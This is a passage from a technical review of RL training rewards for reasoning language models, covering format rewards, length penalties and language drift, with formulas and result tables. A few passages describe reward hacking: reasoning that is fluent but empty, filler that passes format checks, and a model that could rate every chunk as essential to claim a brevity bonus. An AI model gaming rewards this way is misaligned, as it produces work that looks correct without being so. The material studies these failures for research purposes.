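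The template can also lower a model's starting score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) finds that, before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored much higher on MATH-500 without the chat template, the standard markup around a user's question. Training with the template mostly brought the model up to that score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a similar doubt about seven reinforcement-learning papers in a 2025 essay, because most of the papers had reported lower scores for their base models than the official ones, partly due to answer formats and parsing.

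Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured the parsing effect directly. The study compared four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each consisting of a base model and a version of it trained with RLVR, mostly on mathematics. The models answered multiple-choice questions from three general benchmarks. Lyu scored the same outputs twice, first with answer-finding programs from public code and then with a program that also recognizes an answer stated in ordinary text.

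Training raised scores by an average of 22.5 points under the public programs but only 4.0 under the more flexible one, so 82 percent of the reported gain came from the format. The figure was 77 percent when language models read the responses instead. Among outputs with a readable answer, the trained models used a box in 58 percent and the base models in 27 percent. Three of the four trained models came from SimpleRL-Zoo, so they had learned to use the box without a separate format reward.

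The result doesn't apply to every reported gain, and Lyu ran new evaluations rather than reanalyzing the developers' published scores. On free-form mathematics, both the base and the trained models boxed nearly all their readable answers, so almost none of the gain came from box-only parsing. For a 32-billion-parameter model trained with DAPO's recipe, the format accounted for about 2 percent of the gain on general questions, with a 95 percent interval from −18.5 to 19.9 percent.

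Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, provide evidence that contamination doesn't fully explain gains from random rewards. They used newly generated arithmetic problems, which a model can't have memorized, and trained two checkpoints of OLMo 2 on identical outputs with identical random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of pretraining and the other from slightly later, after the model had begun training on more carefully selected data. When both trained on outputs from the later checkpoint, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. The gain therefore depends on the model as well as on the rewards and outputs.

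In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept an instruction to solve the problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. With random rewards, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5 percent to 68.5 percent in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23 percent. They conclude that the instruction brings out abilities the model already has. But the instruction also specifies the answer format, so some of the improvement could come from the model learning to write answers where the scoring program reads them.

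### A controlled test in Greek

A convincing test of a format reward therefore needs a control group with random rewards, and it should measure format compliance separately from accuracy. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) did both in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*. They had fine-tuned several models to reason in the language of the question, and they used one of these, based on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, for their reinforcement-learning experiment. Before fine-tuning, this model never reasoned wholly in Greek on their 5,156 Greek test questions. Afterward it did so about 98 percent of the time, but 24.1 percent of its responses lacked the requested answer line, and in 3.5 percent the answer leaked into the reasoning.

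They trained this model with GRPO and no KL penalty on 2,000 prompts, with eight responses to each. Most prompts were problems in matched Greek and English versions, and 400 included an instruction about which language to reason in. The four training runs, or arms, used the same data order and random seed. One received random rewards. Another was rewarded for correct answers, including the answer line and finishing within 1,536 tokens. The remaining two added rewards for consistent language and for obeying the language instructions.

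The correctness reward also had to interpret numbers in Greek notation, where 17.500 means 17,500. The researchers' earlier scoring program had marked five right answers wrong because it interpreted such numbers in English notation.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos set the criteria for success before training. The rate of missing answer lines had to fall below 10 percent, the leak rate had to fall to 1.5 percent or less, and at least 97 percent of the reasoning had to stay in Greek. If the random-reward arm matched a trained arm on some measure, they would withdraw any claim about that measure.

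| | Reasoning in Greek | Answer line missing | Answer leaked into reasoning | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 97.98% | 24.1% | 3.53% | 73.7% |
| Random rewards | 98.06% | 22.1% | 3.61% | 74.0% |
| Correctness, answer line, finishing | 98.22% | 2.5% | 0.00% | 77.2% |
| Language consistency added | 98.02% | 5.6% | 0.04% | 77.2% |
| Obeying language instructions added | 98.27% | 2.8% | 0.02% | 77.0% |

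The informative rewards nearly eliminated both faults, while random rewards barely changed them. A KL penalty alone would not have fixed either, because the reference model had them too.

However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the format reward. The correctness reward also required an answer on the requested line, so the model could have learned the format from that reward alone, as happened in Open-Reasoner-Zero. The reward for finishing may have helped too, since a response that runs out of tokens is cut off before its answer line.

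The accuracy gains of 3.3 to 3.5 points in the table could also be due to random variation. Kirouane and Petrocheilos had earlier trained one supervised configuration with three different seeds, and accuracy was 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 percent, a range of 7.7 points. Three runs are too few to estimate the usual variation. They therefore draw no conclusions from the gains.

The same seeds also gave missing-line rates of 10, 41 and 3 percent, so a drop from 24.1 to 2.5 percent in a single run could be luck. But the supervised runs each started from the base model, while the four reinforcement-learning arms shared a starting checkpoint. All three arms with informative rewards improved by a similar amount and the arm with random rewards stayed close to where it began, which is much stronger evidence than any single run.

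Some of the accuracy gain may also come from more answers being parsed. Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model scored 83.3 percent on the mathematics questions, against 92.9 percent for the original Qwen model. Among responses with an answer line, they scored 95.8 and 96.0 percent, respectively. Responses without the line may come from harder questions, so this comparison is not entirely fair, but it suggests that much of the gap came from failures to write answers in the requested form.

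The model also kept reasoning in Greek in the arm with no language reward, whereas Llama 3.2's Ukrainian reasoning collapsed. In a separate test, Kirouane and Petrocheilos gave a fine-tuned model the same questions and changed only the language of its reasoning. Accuracy differed by 1.4 points, within the margin of error, so a correctness reward put little pressure on the model to switch to English. The model also almost never reasoned in English on Greek questions at the start of the run, so training had little English reasoning to reinforce, and the run was short.

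Rewarding the model for following language instructions had a smaller effect. When Greek questions included an instruction to reason in English, compliance rose from 44.8 to 53.9 percent, below the 60 percent the researchers had required to call this behavior trainable.

All these results come from one model family with one seed per arm. The researchers trained small added sets of weights instead of the whole network, which may have limited how far the model could drift.

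### What can go inside the tags

A format reward depends on whether the output follows the template, not on what the model writes inside it. DeepSeek chose this for R1-Zero to see how the model's reasoning would develop without rules about content. Mistral went further and told its model to be as casual and as long as it wanted while thinking, which made the outputs more varied and helped exploration.

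An output could satisfy the rules listed in *Magistral* with an empty reasoning section, a copy of the question or a string of unrelated words, as long as the tags and the box were in place. Keeping the reasoning legible therefore requires something other than these rules.

Kirouane and Petrocheilos found this problem when they tested their reward with 28 deliberate attempts to exploit it. An early version gave full marks to fluent Greek text that contained no calculation. They fixed this by requiring the reasoning to include at least one intermediate value other than the final answer. The new rule rejects filler, but it still checks only a measurable property, and an irrelevant calculation would seem to satisfy it too.

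## Length penalties and length targets

Developers add length terms to the reward for three reasons. Some want to discourage responses that come close to the length at which the training code cuts them off. Others want shorter reasoning, because every token takes computing time and reasoning models often write far more than a question needs. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, Arora and Zanette (2025) set out to shorten the reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter model that wrote more than a page to work out 1 + 1. Still others want to let users request a length in the prompt.

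### Warning of a hard cutoff

An output that reaches the maximum length usually has no final answer, so the checker marks it wrong even if the reasoning was sound and nearly finished. *DAPO* treats this as noise in the reward. It first excluded cut-off outputs from the update, which raised the AIME 2024 score from 30 to 36 percent. After one other change, it added a penalty that grows gradually as an answer nears the limit, and the score rose from 38 to 41 percent.

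Mistral used a smaller version of this penalty. With a limit of $l_{\max}$ tokens and a margin of $m$ tokens before it, the length term in *Magistral* is

$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |y| \le l_{\max} - m \\[2pt] -0.1 \cdot \dfrac{|y| - (l_{\max} - m)}{m} & \text{if } l_{\max} - m < |y| \le l_{\max} \\[4pt] -0.1 & \text{if } |y| > l_{\max} \end{cases}$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the output. With a limit of 32,000 and a margin of 4,000, the penalty starts at 28,000 tokens. An answer of 30,000 tokens is halfway through the margin and loses 0.05, and one of 32,000 loses the full 0.1.

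DAPO's penalty has the same shape but goes down to −1. Correct answers score 1 and wrong ones −1, so the full penalty is half the difference between right and wrong. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) keeps this ratio when adapting the penalty to agents with varying budgets. In Magistral's recipe, the full penalty is about a ninth of the difference between right and wrong. With either ratio, a correct answer that just fits within the limit still scores higher than a short wrong one.

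This kind of penalty isn't meant to make reasoning shorter. Mistral's researchers wanted answers to keep growing, so during training they raised the length at which the penalty starts from 16,000 tokens to 24,000 and then 32,000. They had reason to think length helps. When they altered the weights of a trained 24-billion-parameter model in various ways, the copies that wrote longer answers earned more reward, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the length. The copies may have differed in more than length, though, so this doesn't prove that the extra tokens caused the higher reward.

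The length penalty remains common in runs without a KL term. For instance, *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) describes runs that apply it over the last 2,048 tokens and disable the KL penalty.

### How length changes without a length reward

Answers can also grow or shrink because of how the training code averages the loss. The original GRPO averages over the tokens in each answer and then over the answers, so each token in answer $i$ has a weight of $A_i / |o_i|$. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.58, but one has 500 tokens and the other 5,000, training discourages each token of the longer answer only a tenth as strongly. Among correct answers, it encourages each token of the shorter ones more strongly.

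Liu and colleagues conclude in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that GRPO favors short correct answers and long wrong ones because it divides each answer's loss by the answer's length. Answers grew longer throughout R1-Zero's training, which many people took as a sign of deeper reasoning, but they argue that this division may account for some of the growth. They found the same division in all five PPO codebases that they list, including Open-Reasoner-Zero's.

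Their correction divides every answer's loss by the same constant, such as the token limit. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, ordinary GRPO kept making answers longer even after the reward had nearly stopped rising. The corrected version did not, and its wrong answers were much shorter than those from ordinary GRPO.

DAPO and Magistral instead divide by the total number of tokens in the group, so every token counts equally. The DAPO paper reports that very long outputs often contained gibberish or repeated words, and that averaging within each answer barely discouraged this. Dividing by the group total raised DAPO's AIME score by only one point but made training more stable. It also gives longer answers more total weight, as *HISPO* (2026) points out.

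That extra weight doesn't by itself favor long answers. *Cliff* (2026) adds up the advantages of all the tokens in a group. If correctness is the only reward, the advantages of the answers sum to zero, and the total over tokens is

$$\sum_i |o_i|\, A_i = N_{\text{cor}}\, A_{\text{cor}}\, (L_{\text{cor}} - L_{\text{inc}})$$

where $N_{\text{cor}}$ is the number of correct answers, $A_{\text{cor}}$ is their advantage, and $L_{\text{cor}}$ and $L_{\text{inc}}$ are the average lengths of correct and incorrect answers. The total is positive only when the correct answers are longer, so training amplifies whatever link between length and correctness the model's samples already have. This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, but the sum counts every token equally, as DAPO and Magistral do. It therefore describes the corrected loss better than the original one.

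Training without a length reward can make answers longer or shorter. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), answers under plain GRPO shrank almost to nothing, while rewarding good reasoning steps without the length penalty made answers grow without limit. Arora and Zanette's models also wrote shorter answers after training on correctness alone. A fair test of a length penalty therefore has to compare the trained model with one trained without the penalty, not only with the starting model.

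### Rewarding shorter answers

A fixed charge per token would fall most heavily on hard questions, which need more reasoning. Many methods avoid this by comparing each answer with others to the same question. The Kimi team did so when training Kimi k1.5, according to Ning, Kuo and Gomes (2025), in *Learning When to Stop*, by penalizing the longer responses in each group. Ning and colleagues modified this penalty to cover only correct answers and to average zero over them:

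$$R_{\text{length}}(y_i) = \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{mean length} - |y_i|}{\text{max length} - \text{min length}}$$

If three correct answers have 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens, the terms are $+0.42\lambda$, $+0.17\lambda$ and $-0.58\lambda$. These terms cancel out, so the group's total reward can rise only if more of its answers are correct. The researchers found that the penalty could still reduce accuracy. They added a bonus for longer reasoning on questions that the model sometimes got wrong.

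Arora and Zanette multiply the correctness reward by a factor that falls with length:

$$r(y) = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] \left(1 - \alpha\, \sigma\!\left(\frac{|y| - \mu}{s}\right)\right)$$

Here $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the correct answers to that question, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.2$, a correct answer of average length gets a reward of 0.9, and even a very long one gets more than 0.8. A wrong answer gets 0 whatever its length. Arora and Zanette prove that, in an idealized setting, the best policy under this reward is as accurate as the best policy under a reward for correctness alone. The proof concerns the policy that training would reach if it ran to completion, but length rewards mostly cause problems before that point.

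The simplest method is truncation, which gives zero reward to any answer over a limit. *DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applied a 4,000-token limit to the 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. At first, nearly half of the training questions gave no useful signal, because all 16 sampled answers scored zero, mostly for being too long. Under ordinary GRPO, the model's answers became shorter, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 kept falling.

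The researchers left the penalty alone and changed the optimizer in three ways:

- They normalized advantages over the whole batch instead of within each group, which improved accuracy by about 3 points at the same length.
- They raised the upper clipping limit. The old limit often blocked updates to words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which tend to begin a new line of reasoning.
- They discarded questions whose answers were all right or all wrong and sampled others. Without this step, easy questions came to dominate training, and answers settled at about 2,000 tokens, half the limit.

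Together these changes restored the lost accuracy while answers became more than 70 percent shorter. Liu, Dong and colleagues conclude that the choice of optimizer matters more than the design of the penalty. When they tried other penalties with the improved optimizer, the results only fell at different points on the same curve of accuracy against length.

Mistral's researchers, by contrast, found no significant difference between normalizing over a group and normalizing over a batch. The two results are compatible, because a strict 4,000-token limit makes rewards much noisier than a mild penalty near a high cutoff.

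### Requesting a length in the prompt

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, introduced length-controlled policy optimization (LCPO), which trains a model to write a requested number of tokens. Each training prompt ends with an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens", with the number drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. For a target of $n$ tokens, the reward is

$$r_{\text{exact}}(y) = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - \alpha\, \big| n - |y| \big|, \qquad \alpha = 0.0003$$

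A correct answer that is 500 tokens longer or shorter than the target earns a reward of 0.85. The penalty exceeds the reward for correctness only when the answer misses the target by more than 3,333 tokens.

This version makes the model use up its budget even on easy questions. For a second version, which treats $n$ as a maximum, Aggarwal and Welleck trained the model further with

$$r_{\text{max}}(y) = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] \cdot \text{clip}\big(\alpha(n - |y|) + 0.5,\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

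If $\alpha$ is again 0.0003, a correct answer earns 0.5 at exactly the budget, 0.8 at 1,000 tokens under, and 0.2 at 1,000 tokens over. Because the reward falls gradually with length, a correct answer that is slightly too long still scores higher than a wrong one.

On mathematics, the exact version's average length was within about 3 percent of the request. On other kinds of questions, the error was 20 to 40 percent. These figures compare the average length with the target, so answers that are too long or too short cancel out, and individual answers may miss by more. The exact version's accuracy was about 1 percent lower than that of a model trained with the same 4,000-token limit but no length control. The maximum version was as accurate as that model.

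At around 750 tokens, the maximum version also averaged 46.2 percent on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 41.0 percent for the Qwen model of the same size without long reasoning. Training a model to reason at many lengths therefore seems to make it good at short reasoning too.

Naver used the same two rewards in a larger system, according to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025). It chose among five budgets, from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. Training ran for about 300 steps with the exact version, then for 100 with the maximum version.

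The length target can also come from data. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026), a model that imitates real users loses reward if its reply falls outside a range around the real reply's length. Replies that are too short lose more than replies that are too long.

### How a correct answer gets a negative advantage

Rewards for brevity can make GRPO discourage correct answers. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DRPO*, illustrate this with six answers to one question, three of them correct. They apply Arora and Zanette's formula, with rewards that correspond to $\alpha = 1$:

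| Answer | Length in tokens | Reward for correctness | Advantage | Reward with length term | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,000 | 1 | +1 | 0.73 | +1.58 |
| Correct | 2,500 | 1 | +1 | 0.60 | +1.14 |
| Correct | 4,000 | 1 | +1 | 0.20 | −0.17 |
| Wrong (three answers) | 2,800 to 3,800 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −0.85 |

The third answer is correct and gets a higher reward than any wrong one, but its advantage falls from 1 to −0.17. GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group mean, which the two short correct answers raise to 0.25, above the third answer's 0.20. Training therefore makes the long correct answer less likely, including any sound steps in it.

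The sign of the advantage depends only on subtracting the group's mean, so methods that don't divide by the standard deviation can also give correct answers a negative advantage. If a share $p$ of the answers is correct, the correct answers have an average reward of $\bar r$, and incorrect answers earn zero, then the group's mean is $p\,\bar r$. Any correct answer that earns less than this has a negative advantage.

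The example uses an unusually strong penalty. Arora and Zanette set $\alpha$ between 0.05 and 0.4, and even at 0.4 the third answer would keep an advantage of +0.69. But when all the answers in a group are correct, $p$ is 1 and every answer with a below-average reward has a negative advantage, however small $\alpha$ is. The problem is therefore most common on easy questions. It does harm when the model loses reasoning that it needs for harder questions, but it isn't always harmful, since a long answer has to become less likely for shorter ones to replace it.

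Li, Chen and colleagues avoid the negative sign by comparing correct answers only with each other. Each correct answer gets a weight proportional to $e^{-|y|/(C\lambda)}$, where $C$ is the maximum length and $\lambda$ sets how strongly length counts. If $C\lambda$ is 2,000 tokens and the weights are scaled to average 1, the three correct answers get 1.40, 1.09 and 0.51. Training then encourages all three, but the shorter ones more strongly.

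### Why outputs suddenly collapse

A length penalty sometimes works well for hundreds of steps before outputs become very short and accuracy drops sharply. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes this as a common failure when developers add length penalties to GRPO, often early in training. GRPO-λ, one method it covers, penalizes length only on the questions the model already answers most reliably.

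Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, studied which penalties cause the collapse. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems for 1,200 steps, with 16 answers per question and a variety of rewards. Several runs gave correct answers a bonus of up to 0.3 for brevity and differed in $\beta$, the weight of a separate length term for wrong answers. The table shows accuracy on MATH-500 and the average number of tokens:

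| Step | $\beta = 0$, first run | $\beta = 0$, second run | $\beta = 0.01$ | $\beta = 0.05$ | $\beta = 0.10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6%, 4,678 | 87.8%, 2,778 | 87.8%, 2,879 | 88.0%, 3,366 | 86.8%, 3,874 |
| 800 | 87.0%, 2,977 | 67.8%, 970 | 65.4%, 1,005 | 62.8%, 832 | 82.8%, 1,812 |
| 1,200 | 84.4%, 2,255 | 59.6%, 591 | 65.8%, 901 | 61.8%, 991 | 66.2%, 1,453 |

Before training, the model scored 88.8 percent with 5,553 tokens. All three runs with a length term for wrong answers collapsed, even the one with a weight of 0.01.

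This happens because a penalty on long wrong answers rewards the model for making its wrong answers shorter. In groups with both right and wrong answers, this pressure is weak but constant. In groups where every answer is wrong, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies even a tiny penalty, just as it magnifies a small language bonus. In a group of two wrong answers of different lengths, the shorter one gets an advantage of +1 and the longer one −1, whether $\beta$ is 0.01 or 0.3. If a model solves a question 20 percent of the time, all 16 answers will be wrong in about 3 percent of groups.

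These advantages don't get smaller when the penalty does. Lee and colleagues are wrong that they can grow without limit as the lengths become more alike, because normalization keeps any advantage in a group of 16 below about 3.9.

Rewarding brevity only among correct answers removes this incentive. If every answer in a group is wrong, they all get the same reward and cause no update, and a model gains nothing from a short answer unless the answer is right. Penalties with a fixed threshold also seem relatively safe, because they stop pushing answers to get shorter once every answer is under the limit.

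Yet one of the two runs with $\beta = 0$ also collapsed. The same magnification happens when every answer in a group is correct. Arora and Zanette calculate that if such rewards are spread evenly between $1 - \alpha$ and 1, the shortest answer has an advantage of $\sqrt{3}$ for any $\alpha$. When they tried dividing by the standard deviation, length and accuracy both fell rapidly, so they left that step out. With 16 answers per group, every answer is correct in 0.3 percent of groups at 70 percent accuracy and in 19 percent at 90 percent accuracy, so the pressure to shorten answers rises as the model improves.

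The evidence against penalizing wrong answers is weaker than Lee and colleagues suggest. One failure in two runs might suggest that a run with $\beta = 0$ has an even chance of collapsing. If so, three other runs would all collapse by chance one time in eight. The formula printed for these runs also penalizes short wrong answers more than long ones, the opposite of what the explanation requires, though this may be a misprint.

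Across all their experiments, Lee and colleagues count eight collapses in eight runs with a continuous length penalty on wrong answers, and one in six runs with other designs. One of the eight, GRPO-LEAD, gives every wrong answer −1 regardless of length, so it belongs in the second group. Moving it would change the counts to seven of seven and two of seven, which is still a large difference.

The proposed method, ACOER, gives a brevity bonus only to correct answers and adjusts the bonus during training. It measures length against a budget that follows the recent average length of correct answers but never falls below 512 tokens. The weight of the bonus starts at 0.02, rises slowly while accuracy holds, and falls faster when accuracy drops by more than 2 points. The ACOER run didn't collapse. But by the researchers' reasoning, changing the weight should have little effect in groups where every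 answer is correct, so the moving budget may matter more.

Lee and colleagues also found that, in the runs that collapsed, the share of groups with identical rewards rose above half about 200 steps before accuracy fell, which makes this share a useful warning sign.

### Removing steps that the answer needs

A penalty on total length doesn't distinguish a repeated check from a necessary step. In *Step-GRPO* (2026), accuracy under a fixed penalty fell from about 82 to 74 percent as answers became shorter. With a penalty that compared reasoning steps within each group, length fell from about 9,000 tokens to 4,000 and accuracy stayed near 82 percent. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) similarly reports that a penalty on the whole answer shortened outputs quickly, but one weighted by each step's contribution gave equal or better accuracy with far fewer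 tokens.

*Self-Compression of Chain-of-Thought via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses one network with different prompts to write the reasoning, divide it into chunks and rate each chunk's importance $w$ from 1 to 5. The length penalty multiplies each chunk's length by $5 - w$, so chunks rated 5 add nothing to it.

In this design, all three roles share the same reward, so the model could earn the full brevity bonus by rating every chunk 5 and shortening nothing. The reward does not rule this out, but answers did become shorter in the experiments, so training evidently did not settle on this strategy.

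### Tokens saved and accuracy lost

The table compares the main results for shortening. The first five rows with Qwen3-1.7B come from Lee and colleagues' experiments.

| Method | Model | Benchmark | Change in tokens | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACOER | Qwen3-1.7B | MATH-500 | −62% | 88.8% to 88.4% |
| ACOER | Qwen3-1.7B | OlympiadBench | −46% | 55.3%, unchanged |
| ACOER | Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2025 | −33% | 30.0% to 36.7% |
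| Correctness reward only | Qwen3-1.7B | MATH-500 | −26% | 88.8%, unchanged |
| Fixed penalty on all answers | Qwen3-1.7B | MATH-500 | −90% | 88.8% to 68.0% |
| Chen and colleagues | four models, 1.5B to 8B | mathematics benchmarks | −11% to −39% | +4.3% to +10.0% |
| *DLER* | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | overall | more than −70% | no loss |
| *DRPO* | a 1.5B model | GSM8K | −77% | −1.1% |
| Arora and Zanette, $\alpha = 0.1$ | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | −30% | −1 point |
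| Arora and Zanette, $\alpha = 0.2$ | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | −36% | −2 points |

The better methods remove between a third and three quarters of the tokens and lose at most about 2 points. Part of this reduction would have happened anyway, since training on correctness alone removed 26 percent of the tokens from Qwen3-1.7B's answers. The two models distilled from R1 also had no earlier reinforcement learning of their own, so they probably had more unnecessary tokens to remove than a fully trained model would.

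Averages also hide losses on hard problems. On the easiest level of MATH-500, ACOER removed 79 percent of the tokens without reducing accuracy. On the hardest level, it removed 53 percent, and accuracy fell from 78.4 to 74.6 percent. The gain on AIME 2025 is two questions out of 30, and Lee and colleagues don't treat their small accuracy gains as significant.

In the run with a fixed penalty on all answers, how successful the penalty looked depended heavily on when training stopped. At step 400, the model used 41 percent fewer tokens and still scored 86.8 percent, so a developer who stopped there would have thought the penalty quite successful.

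### Length as a substitute for a KL penalty

Length penalties overlap with the KL penalty in that both discourage endless repetition. The KL penalty helped prevent this and other failures in training on human feedback, and a model that repeats itself until the cutoff loses reward under any of these rules.

Like other targeted rewards, a length term constrains only the property it measures, and Magistral's has no effect on answers shorter than its threshold.

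A reward for brevity can also push the model away from the reference model. Suppose the reference model answers a question in under 2,000 tokens 1 percent of the time. A policy that always does so has a KL divergence from the reference model of at least $\log 100$, or 4.6 nats, on that question, even if its style doesn't change. A KL penalty would therefore counteract the length reward.

Shorter answers contain fewer tokens over which divergence from the reference model can add up, so total divergence would fall if divergence per token stayed the same. But shortening usually changes the text as well. Aggarwal and Welleck's model used self-correction and checking words about twice as often, relative to length, in 4,096-token answers as in 512-token ones. The model therefore reasoned differently in short answers, with less checking. A brevity reward also favors an abbreviated or cryptic style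 if that saves tokens, which would make answers harder to read.

A length reward can also shorten reasoning that isn't in words. Ning and colleagues applied theirs to a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. They had already trained the model to reason by passing internal vectors from one step to the next instead of writing text, so a reader could not follow its reasoning with or without the length reward. The reward cut the reasoning length by 53 percent without lowering accuracy on arithmetic problems.

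Some developers use both a length term and a KL penalty. Arora and Zanette kept a KL weight of 0.001, as did the researchers who trained the user simulators. DRPO combines the two more closely. It is derived by finding the distribution over correct answers that favors short ones while staying close in KL to the current policy's correct answers. Correct answers of equal length keep their relative odds, as in any KL-penalised optimum. However, DRPO measures closeness to the latest policy, so small departures can accumulate, as with R1-Zero's moving reference.

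## Changes in the model that these rewards do not prevent

Rewards for language, format or length do not measure a text's other properties, which can still change during training. In *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, for example, Sullivan and Koller (2026) trained a small Llama model on grade-school arithmetic problems. One problem asks what John pays a dog groomer who charges $100 but gives him a 30 percent discount. The model wrote that the total cost of the dog was $100, subtracted $30, and correctly concluded that the grooming cost $70. Its solution is short, in English and in the required format, but "the dog" has come to mean the grooming.

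Grammar, the link between the reasoning and the answer, and the number of different solutions a model produces can all change in the same way. Researchers need a separate experiment to find out whether a KL penalty would have prevented any of these changes, and few have run one.

### A measure of language drift

Sullivan and Koller define the *language drift* of a model $\pi$ as

$$\text{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{KL}\big(P_{\text{human}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

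where $P_{\text{human}}$ is the distribution of reasoning and answers that people would write for a prompt $x$. Nobody can compute this distribution, so they treat it as a fixed but unknown point of comparison.

The usual KL penalty compares the policy with the reference model instead of with human language. It also runs in the opposite direction, from policy to reference, and this difference matters a great deal. Suppose people solve a problem in ten readable ways, each about 10 percent of the time, and write a certain piece of gibberish one time in a million. The table compares two models by both measures, in nats.

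| Model | Human language to model (Sullivan and Koller) | Model to human language (usual direction) |
|---|---|---|
| Almost always writes one readable solution, and each of the other nine with probability $10^{-12}$ | 22.6 | 2.3 |
| Writes the gibberish half the time and otherwise varies its solutions as people do | 0.7 | 6.2 |

By Sullivan and Koller's measure, the model that writes only readable text has drifted over thirty times as far as the one that writes gibberish half the time. If the nine neglected solutions become even rarer, the 22.6 grows without limit, while the 2.3 does not change. Their measure therefore mostly captures how much of the human range a model has lost rather than how strange its text is.

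### Three theorems about drift

The first theorem concerns RLVR with a reward for correct answers alone. Sullivan and Koller represent a training run as any sequence of models whose average reward never falls, and prove that drift in such a sequence has no upper limit. For each question, they pick one chain of thought and follow it with the correct answer. A policy $\pi^*$ that always writes this output earns the highest possible reward. They then mix it with the starting model:

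$$\pi_n = \frac{1}{n+1}\,\pi_0 + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n+1}\right)\pi^*$$

As $n$ grows, the reward rises toward its maximum and the probability of every other chain of thought falls toward zero. People would sometimes write those other chains of thought, so the drift goes to infinity.

The proof uses the chain of thought that people are least likely to write, but it would work equally well with the most readable one. The drift becomes infinite because the model becomes certain of what to write. If drift were measured in the usual direction, even a policy that always wrote gibberish would be only a finite distance from human language, because Sullivan and Koller assume that texts have limited length and that people have some small probability of writing any of them.

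The theorem would also hold for a run with an ordinary KL penalty. If a policy makes one rare wrong output ever rarer, the penalised objective barely changes, but the drift still grows without limit. So the theorem can't show that dropping the penalty causes drift. These objections leave only the familiar point that a correctness reward doesn't depend on the chain of thought.

The second theorem shows that drift in supervised fine-tuning has a finite limit. A run here is a sequence of models whose cross-entropy with the data distribution never rises. Sullivan and Koller assume that this distribution gives every possible text some probability, so cross-entropy becomes very large if a model gives almost no probability to any one text.

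However, the limit can be too large to have any effect in practice. It grows with the largest ratio between the probability of a text in human language and its probability under the data distribution. If each token of a 200-token solution is on average twice as likely in human language as under the data distribution, the ratio for that solution is $2^{200}$, or about $10^{60}$.

According to the third theorem, relaxing any limit on drift raises the maximum reward. The highest reward requires never giving a wrong answer. People sometimes give wrong answers, so a model that never does has infinite drift. Any model with finite drift could earn more by making fewer mistakes. Sullivan and Koller conclude that developers can't limit language drift without also limiting performance.

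That conclusion is stronger than the proof supports. Suppose people solve a problem correctly 90 percent of the time and make a readable mistake 10 percent of the time. A model that writes the same solutions but makes the mistake only 1 percent of the time has a drift of 0.14 nats. At 0.1 percent the drift is 0.37, and each further tenfold reduction adds about 0.23. The model still writes ordinary English, and all of the drift comes from making the mistake less often than people do.

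Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the change can be entirely in the answers. They reply that if people usually fail at a task, a model that kept their faulty reasoning but gave correct answers would have changed what the reasoning means. This is true of such a model, but another model could write correct, readable reasoning that people seldom find. The theorem also doesn't show how much reward a model loses under a given limit, and they haven't tested it experimentally. They cite the slight loss in performance DeepSeek saw from its language reward as consistent with the theorem, though they doubt whether mixing languages counts as drift.

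### Adding language, format and length rewards

The first theorem covers only a reward for correctness. Sullivan and Koller don't discuss targeted rewards, so applying the theorem to runs that use them is an inference. The mixing proof still works whenever some output earns the highest possible total reward, because moving toward that output never lowers the average reward. But it would also work for a reward that graded readability perfectly, so the formal extension is of little use for judging targeted rewards.

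Hard-to-read text can earn full marks, as with the garbled Korean solution in the earlier example. The grooming solution would satisfy all of Magistral's checks if its tags and box were in place, because its odd use of "the dog" falls in the within-group term, which targeted rewards do not constrain.

Training may not find such text. Sullivan and Koller say that RLVR permits drift but does not necessarily cause it, and they cite Shenfeld and colleagues' result that training tends to keep a model close to its starting point. They hypothesize that drift appears when a task is new to the model. Training only has to make existing solutions more frequent when the model can already solve a problem, but otherwise the model has to discover new behavior, and the reward does not keep the language of that behavior ordinary.

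### The experiment with small models

To test this, Sullivan and Koller trained base versions of Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (1 billion) and Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion) on GSM8K. Half of the runs used DAPO's variant of GRPO with a reward for correct answers, and half used supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions. After searching for the best settings, they ran each combination of model and training method with five random seeds, for 30 runs in all. They report no run with a KL penalty.

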